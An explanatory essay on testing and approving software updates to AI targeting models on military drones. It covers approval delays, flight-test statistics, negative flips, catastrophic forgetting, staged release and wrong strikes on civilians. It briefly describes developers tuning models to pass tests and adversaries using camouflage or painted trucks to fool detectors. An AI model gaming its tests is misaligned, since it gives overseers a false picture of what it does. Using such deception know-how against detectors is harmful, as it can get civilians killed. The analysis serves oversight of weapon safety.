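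Governments then gave an expert group until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. UNITED24 Media reported in August that states were still negotiating and had not agreed on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A new protocol would enter into force six months after 20 states accepted it. As of December 2026, the talks have therefore produced no binding rule on software updates for any army.

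A growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The ICRC has proposed banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A model that kept learning during missions would have trouble meeting that standard, because its users would be flying software nobody had tested. A frozen model could meet it more easily, since every drone carries the version the testers examined, but this advantage shrinks if a new version arrives before the testers finish.

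### The costs of waiting and of hurrying

People who want faster approval argue that waiting also leads to deaths. With a six-week countermeasure delay and the earlier illustrative hit rates, adding two weeks of approval to a one-week update lag lowers the average hit rate from 64 to 57 percent, so about 76 fewer of every 1,000 drones hit their targets. The trucks that get through carry shells to Russian guns, and drone crews have to risk more flights to stop them. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made the same complaint about "slow-moving bureaucracy", given how quickly the threat changes.

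This argument is weaker if approval is only a small part of the lag. In the slow case in the earlier timetable, checking took one week out of more than ten, so skipping it would save little time. A rushed version of the model can also get soldiers killed by missing ordinary trucks that the old version found.

The main reason for caution is that many drones share the same model. A tired pilot may attack the wrong vehicle once, but after a faulty update, any drone running the model could make the same mistake when it encounters a similar vehicle. Suppose a new version sends one drone in 100 to a civilian or friendly vehicle. At 110 launches a day, roughly the reported rate for Hornets in the summer of 2026, that would cause about 11 wrong attacks in ten days.

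An enemy could also provoke such mistakes on purpose. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that rushed changes to the directive could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. A host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing an incident. For example, the enemy could paint a civilian truck to resemble a target that the newest model had just been trained to recognize.

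Those who favour faster review can answer that the old version may be just as dangerous. If it mistakes snow-covered ambulances for army trucks, drones may attack ambulances for as long as the correction is under review. The 2023 directive supports this point by requiring weapons that engineers can correct quickly. It also states that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking. It is fair to compare the new version's likely mistakes with those of the version already in use.

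That comparison requires evidence about both versions, and a manufacturer rushing to release an update may have little evidence about the new one. The argument for updating quickly is therefore strongest when the correction is narrow and the old version's fault is well documented, and weakest when the update trains the model to attack something it used to ignore.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the directive on broader grounds, calling it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomous weapons. Testing each new version of the software won't satisfy someone who believes that software should never select human targets.

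### Possible compromises

An army could approve the process for producing updates instead of each update. Officials would examine where the images come from, which tests every version must pass, who can release it and how crews can restore the previous version. A version that followed the approved process could then go out immediately. Civilian regulators already do something similar. The EU's AI Act lets makers of some high-risk systems describe planned changes in their initial assessment and later make those changes without a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve plans for changes to AI in medical devices.

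Medical AI, however, rarely faces an opponent who studies each release. A standard set of test images will contain last month's nets and decoys, and a maker who retrains until a version passes may fit the model to the test. Independent testers could reduce this risk by keeping some images secret and replacing them regularly.

The process could also require a gradual release. If only a tenth of the drones in the previous example had the faulty version for the first ten days, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 11 to about one. But the other nine-tenths would still be using the outdated model, and a single wrong attack might look like an accident.

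Another option is to set limits on how a model may change. An approval could allow updates that add new pictures of the same military trucks but require a fresh review for a new type of target or a new region. Directive 3000.09 works partly this way, since a version that stays within an earlier approval needs no new senior review.

Limits on the training images alone would not be enough, because retraining changes parameters that the model also uses to classify other objects. Training it on images of striped trucks could change how it classifies buses, even if no one added a picture of a bus. The limits therefore also need to cover performance, such as a cap on the share of civilian vehicles that a new version may flag.

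An operator who confirms each target catches some mistakes whatever their cause, so human confirmation could justify lighter tests of the model. But confirmation works less well if a bad update makes the model propose more wrong targets. Suppose five of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and the operator rejects 80 percent of those, so one is approved. If an update raises the number of wrong targets to 15 and the busier operator rejects only 60 percent of them, six are approved.

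Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software. Operators with only seconds to decide do face that pressure, but their confirmation is still useful, because a person looking at a clear picture can easily recognise a school bus. Confirmation gives much less protection when the picture is blurred, and none after the radio link drops. If the software then loses the approved truck and locks onto another vehicle, no operator can stop it.

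Drone makers can also keep safety functions separate from the recognition model. One program could enforce the permitted area and time limit and carry out the command to abort, while the model only proposes or tracks targets. If an update can't alter that program, testers can concentrate on the new model and on whether the two still work together. This design fits the directive's requirement that a weapon complete its attack within the area and time its commanders intend, and otherwise stop or get the operator's input.

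Such a program can keep a bad model from attacking outside the permitted area, but it can't distinguish a bus from a truck inside that area. It also needs the drone's correct position, so if an enemy spoofs that position, the program could enforce the boundary around the wrong village.

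## How much can be tested in a week

The number of test flights an updated model needs depends on what the test has to show. Suppose a correction is meant to raise the hit rate against trucks under a new net from 30 to 70 percent. Testers fly 20 drones at such trucks and require at least 10 hits. The model will pass 98 percent of the time if the correction works, and about 5 percent of the time if it has no effect. The test takes half a day at 40 flights a day. Showing that the same model almost never picks a wrong target takes far longer.

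### Flights without a failure

Suppose a model picks a wrong target on a share r of flights, and an error on one flight doesn't make an error on another more or less likely. The chance of n flights without an error is then (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no errors can ask how large r could be and still give a clean record 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

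or about 3/n when n is large. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. Epidemiologists call the approximation the rule of three, and *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) derives it for experiments on animals. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads financial documents.

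| Upper bound on error rate | Flights needed, all without an error | Days at 40 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 749 |

Five days at 40 flights a day give 200 flights and, if the model makes no errors, an upper bound of 1.5 percent on its error rate. This bound applies to the whole mixture of conditions in the test. If the testers divide the flights equally among ten conditions, such as snow, dusk and woodland, each condition gets 20 flights and a bound of 14 percent. A model that picks a wrong target on one snowy flight in eight would still have a 7 percent chance of making no errors in its 20 flights in snow.

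A single error in the 200 flights raises the overall bound to 2.35 percent. But rejecting every version that makes an error would also reject many good ones, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has a 63 percent chance of at least one error in 200 flights. Its maker may be tempted to repeat the test until a week passes without an error, and the bound then no longer holds.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers that developers may have already tuned a system to pass. A drone maker could do this by raising the score threshold until the software hardly ever proposes a target. The drone would then select no wrong targets but miss most of the trucks, so testers have to count hits as well as errors.

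A second week of flights would halve the bound to 0.75 percent, but it would also raise the update lag from one week to two. In the earlier example, that lowers the average hit rate from 0.64 to 0.60, or about 43 fewer hits per 1,000 drones. Whether the second week is worthwhile depends on the faults it is likely to find. If a version picks a wrong target on 1 percent of flights, one week of testing has an 87 percent chance of revealing the fault, and two weeks have a 98 percent chance. If the rate is 0.1 percent, the chances are 18 and 33 percent. The second week adds little for common faults and will probably miss rare ones.

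### Why images prove less than flights

A maker can run a new version on tens of thousands of stored images overnight, without using up a drone. Suppose it has videos of 200 approaches, each with 300 frames. If the model makes no errors on these 60,000 images, the formula seems to give a bound of 0.005 percent.

The formula doesn't apply, because neighbouring frames show the same truck in the same light. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) explains that sampling a signal more often adds less and less information, and corrects its test results for this. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video. With m = 300 and an illustrative ρ of 0.9, the 60,000 frames count as about 222 independent images, and the bound is 1.3 percent.

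Training and testing on frames from the same video can also inflate a detector's score. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) measured this error on VisDrone, a collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. When the researchers divided the images at random, the small detector YOLOv8n scored 38.0 percent on the images its developers would use to check it, but only 29.1 percent on a separate test set. When they kept similar scenes together, the scores were 30.6 and 29.2 percent. Keeping the scenes together barely changed the test score, but it would have given developers a much more accurate estimate of it.

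The size of this error varies. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), each of the first two steps of moving related images into both the training and test sets raised detection scores by more than 12 percent. But *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) found almost no effect with eye scans, even though random division left about 77 percent of the test images sharing a patient with a training image. That collection had 2.5 images per patient, compared with 35 per video in VisDrone, which may explain part of the difference. Drone footage is closer to VisDrone, so a maker should keep each video, and preferably each place, in only one of the sets.

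Even a perfectly divided collection can't show how a model will handle a new disguise. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports that new camouflage lowered detection scores by at least 47.1 percent on detectors it was not designed against. Test flights have the same limitation unless the testers invent new disguises.

The choice of images also depends on the purpose of the test. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends finding a classifier's faults with images that surprise it, but estimating its performance with a varied selection. A test set full of surprising images would overstate a targeting model's error rate at the front.

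### What retraining breaks

An updated model can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these failures negative flips and measures their share of all N test images:

(1/N) × (number of images the old version got right and the new one gets wrong).

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained image classifiers on some of the classes in a collection, then trained new versions on all of them. In one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate on the original classes fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent. But 6.14 percent of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified, so 9.37 percent did the reverse.

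In another comparison, the new version was worse overall, and 9.15 percent of the images flipped from right to wrong. The researchers' best training method cut that to 6.02 percent. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures, it cut right-to-wrong flips from 14.04 to 9.26 percent. The method penalises the new version for departing from the old one's correct answers, so training requires the old model, but the drone's computer does no extra work.

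These figures are probably too high for a model that only has to learn a new net. Ricci and colleagues explain that negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes, and a truck under a net still belongs to the truck class. But after updates that added no classes, malware detectors also missed some malware they had caught before, so a maker can't assume that a narrow correction is harmless.

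*Alteron* (2026) tested text classifiers through three version changes and flagged 16 losses in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Overall accuracy did not reveal them. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, caused the most losses. Drone makers who shrink a model to fit a cheap chip should therefore test the small version itself, even if the large one has passed.

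The testing software can be wrong too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a fault in the program its researchers built to test a video model. The program had included empty entries in an average. A targeting team that updates its model and its testing program in the same week may have trouble telling which update changed the score.

Updates can do much more damage when developers continue training a model only on new images. The model can lose older abilities almost entirely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a detector to find drones in thermal images, using three collections one after another. After training on the last collection, which contained mostly tiny targets and no large ones, the detector's score on the first collection fell from 64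 to 7 percent, and its score for large targets fell to zero. It scored only 8 percent on the new collection.

The usual remedy is to mix old images into the new training set. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with 300 images from the first collection, divided equally among four target sizes. The final score on that collection was about 36 percent when they chose typical images of each size and 45 percent when they chose images at random within each size. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

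*Learning on the Fly* (Nae, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with YOLOv11-nano, a detector small enough for drones. The researchers trained it on five classes, one after another, using drone video and vehicle pictures. When they replayed 5 percent of the old images, scores on earlier classes fell by an average of 11.65 points with random selection and 5.28 points when they favoured images the detector had started to miss. When they replayed 25 percent, there was no loss.

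The results with 5 percent also varied widely between three runs of the same procedure. Two versions trained the same way can therefore forget different amounts, so testers have to check the version that will go on the drones.

Other results are less worrying. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a classifier of drone radio signals. Its accuracy on old classes fell to zero without stored examples, but returned to 100 percent when a very small number were kept. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) trained a detector on fruit and saw no loss in performance on everyday objects. However, they kept the original output layers for the old objects, so their test was easier than one that replaced the whole model.

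Ukrainian makers with millions of labelled frames can probably avoid catastrophic forgetting by including enough old images in the training data. If they include too few, a test on old images will reveal the forgetting within minutes. Negative flips are harder to find because they may affect only a few unusual views of a truck. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that an update can also make a model vulnerable to deliberate attacks that the old version withstood, so the regression test should include old adversarial patterns too.

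### Ways to shorten the test

A drone maker could fly fewer tests by counting some of the flights the previous version completed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier testing could count when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. In its numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. For a drone maker with 40 test flights a day, 120 fewer flights would save three days.

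The saving depends on strong assumptions. The example starts with 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones without failures raises confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 from 84 to 90 percent, so most of that confidence existed before any test drives. The car's software also stayed the same, and the researchers left software changes for later work.

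Testing has to establish that a retrained targeting model is no worse than the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that reliability claims require tests of the same software version, and that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned parts. Data from old flights can still help testers decide where to look for problems.

Simulation can replace some test flights if it predicts real results. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that picked up objects. They ran 60 trials both in reality and in simulation, used the average difference to correct the simulator's results, and then added hundreds of simulated trials. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25 percent. The same reduction would cut a five-day flight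 test to about four days.

In one experiment, however, simulated and real results had almost no correlation, so the method did not reduce the amount of real testing needed. A drone maker would have the same problem if the simulated net looked too clean or the simulated camera too sharp, and would need real flights to discover it. The method also estimates only average performance, so a simulator that predicts the hit rate well may still leave out the strange object that causes a wrong strike.

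Testing only the part that changed is faster still. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied simulated robots that complete a task with a chain of separately trained modules. Replacing one module changed the success rate of the whole task by between -59 and +55 points. Testing the new module alone agreed with a strict reference test on 75 percent of 48 updates. Retesting the whole chain did no better, partly because it allowed small losses that the reference test did not. The best method retested the whole chain only in close cases, and it reached 81 percent agreement with half the testing effort.

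That still leaves about one wrong verdict in five. A targeting model also feeds its output to a tracker, and a new version that draws its boxes slightly differently could disrupt the tracking. A retrained model has no separate changed part that could be tested alone. A small change isn't necessarily safe either. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the trained parameters changed less during the training that ruined the detector than during an earlier stage that preserved 95 percent of its original score.

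Makers can instead compare the two versions' outputs. If the versions give different results on 800 of 10,000 unlabelled images, one person can check those 800 in under seven hours, at 30 seconds an image. *MetaSel* (2025) uses a similar comparison between an adapted model and its predecessor to choose which images to label. This finds many negative flips with little labelling, but it misses the errors that both versions make. The maker still has to run the new version on all the images, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which correct answers an updated language model would lose.

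### Releasing to a few units first

An army can also release a model gradually and treat the first combat flights as part of the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which developers of self-driving cars start with a limited release and use each period of safe operation to justify the next stage.

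If a tenth of 110 daily launches used a new targeting model, the army would need 18 days to collect 200 flights. Waiting that long before a full release would raise the lag for the remaining drones from seven days to 25 and lower their average hit rate from 0.64 to 0.55. Collecting 20 flights would take only two days if all the attacks were on netted trucks. A limited release is therefore better for checking the correction than for ruling out rare errors.

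The method assumes that the first units face typical conditions and that someone observes the results. A unit on open steppe won't discover that a model mistakes tree trunks for gun barrels. If a quarter of the 200 drones disappear and no one learns what they hit, the bound is based on only 150 flights and rises to 2 percent. That figure holds only if the missing drones behaved like the others, but a drone that attacked the wrong vehicle may be less likely to appear in a report.

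If the new version is faulty, units can return to the old one, but this limits the damage only if they notice the fault and reinstall the old software quickly. The fault in the earlier example, which sent one drone in 100 to the wrong vehicle, would cause about three more wrong strikes during a three-day reinstallation if crews kept flying. Commanders may also be reluctant to go back because the old version still misses trucks under the new net. Keeping both versions on every drone would make the switch much faster, provided the computer has enough storage and the crew can tell which version is active.

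### Why a high hit rate doesn't rule out rare wrong strikes

Suppose two versions of the model each hit 140 military trucks in 200 flights. All 60 of the first version's misses land in empty fields, but three of the second version's misses hit civilian cars. Their hit rates are identical, so testers also have to record what each drone hit when it missed its target. They can't find this difference on a test range with no civilian vehicles.

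Image scores have the same weakness. Patil and colleagues warn that a model can score well on average while failing on a rare group. If 20 of 10,000 images show ambulances, a model that labels every ambulance a military truck and gets everything else right scores 99.8 percent.

Ruling out such strikes directly takes a very large number of flights. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of the safety protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had a target failure probability of one in 10,000. By the formula, reaching 99 percent confidence in that figure takes about 46,000 independent tests. At 40 flights a day, that would take more than three years, and a targeting model would have gone through many versions by then.

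An ordinary flight test provides even less evidence than the number of flights suggests, because most flights never come near a protected person or object. If one flight in 50 passes an ambulance, 200 flights include only four encounters. With no attacks in four encounters, the upper bound on the attack rate is 53 percent, so a model that attacks half the ambulances it encounters could still pass.

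Testers can get a much tighter bound by driving an ambulance into view on purpose. If the model never targets it in 299 independent encounters, the bound on wrong strikes is 1 percent per encounter. If drones meet an ambulance on one flight in 50, that means at most one wrong strike in 5,000 flights, compared with one in 67 from the ordinary week of testing. The result covers only ambulances like those in the test, so school buses would need a separate test. The per-flight estimate also depends on where the drones fly. If military trucks move onto roads that ambulances use, the drones will meet more ambulances and may attack more of them, even though the model is the same.
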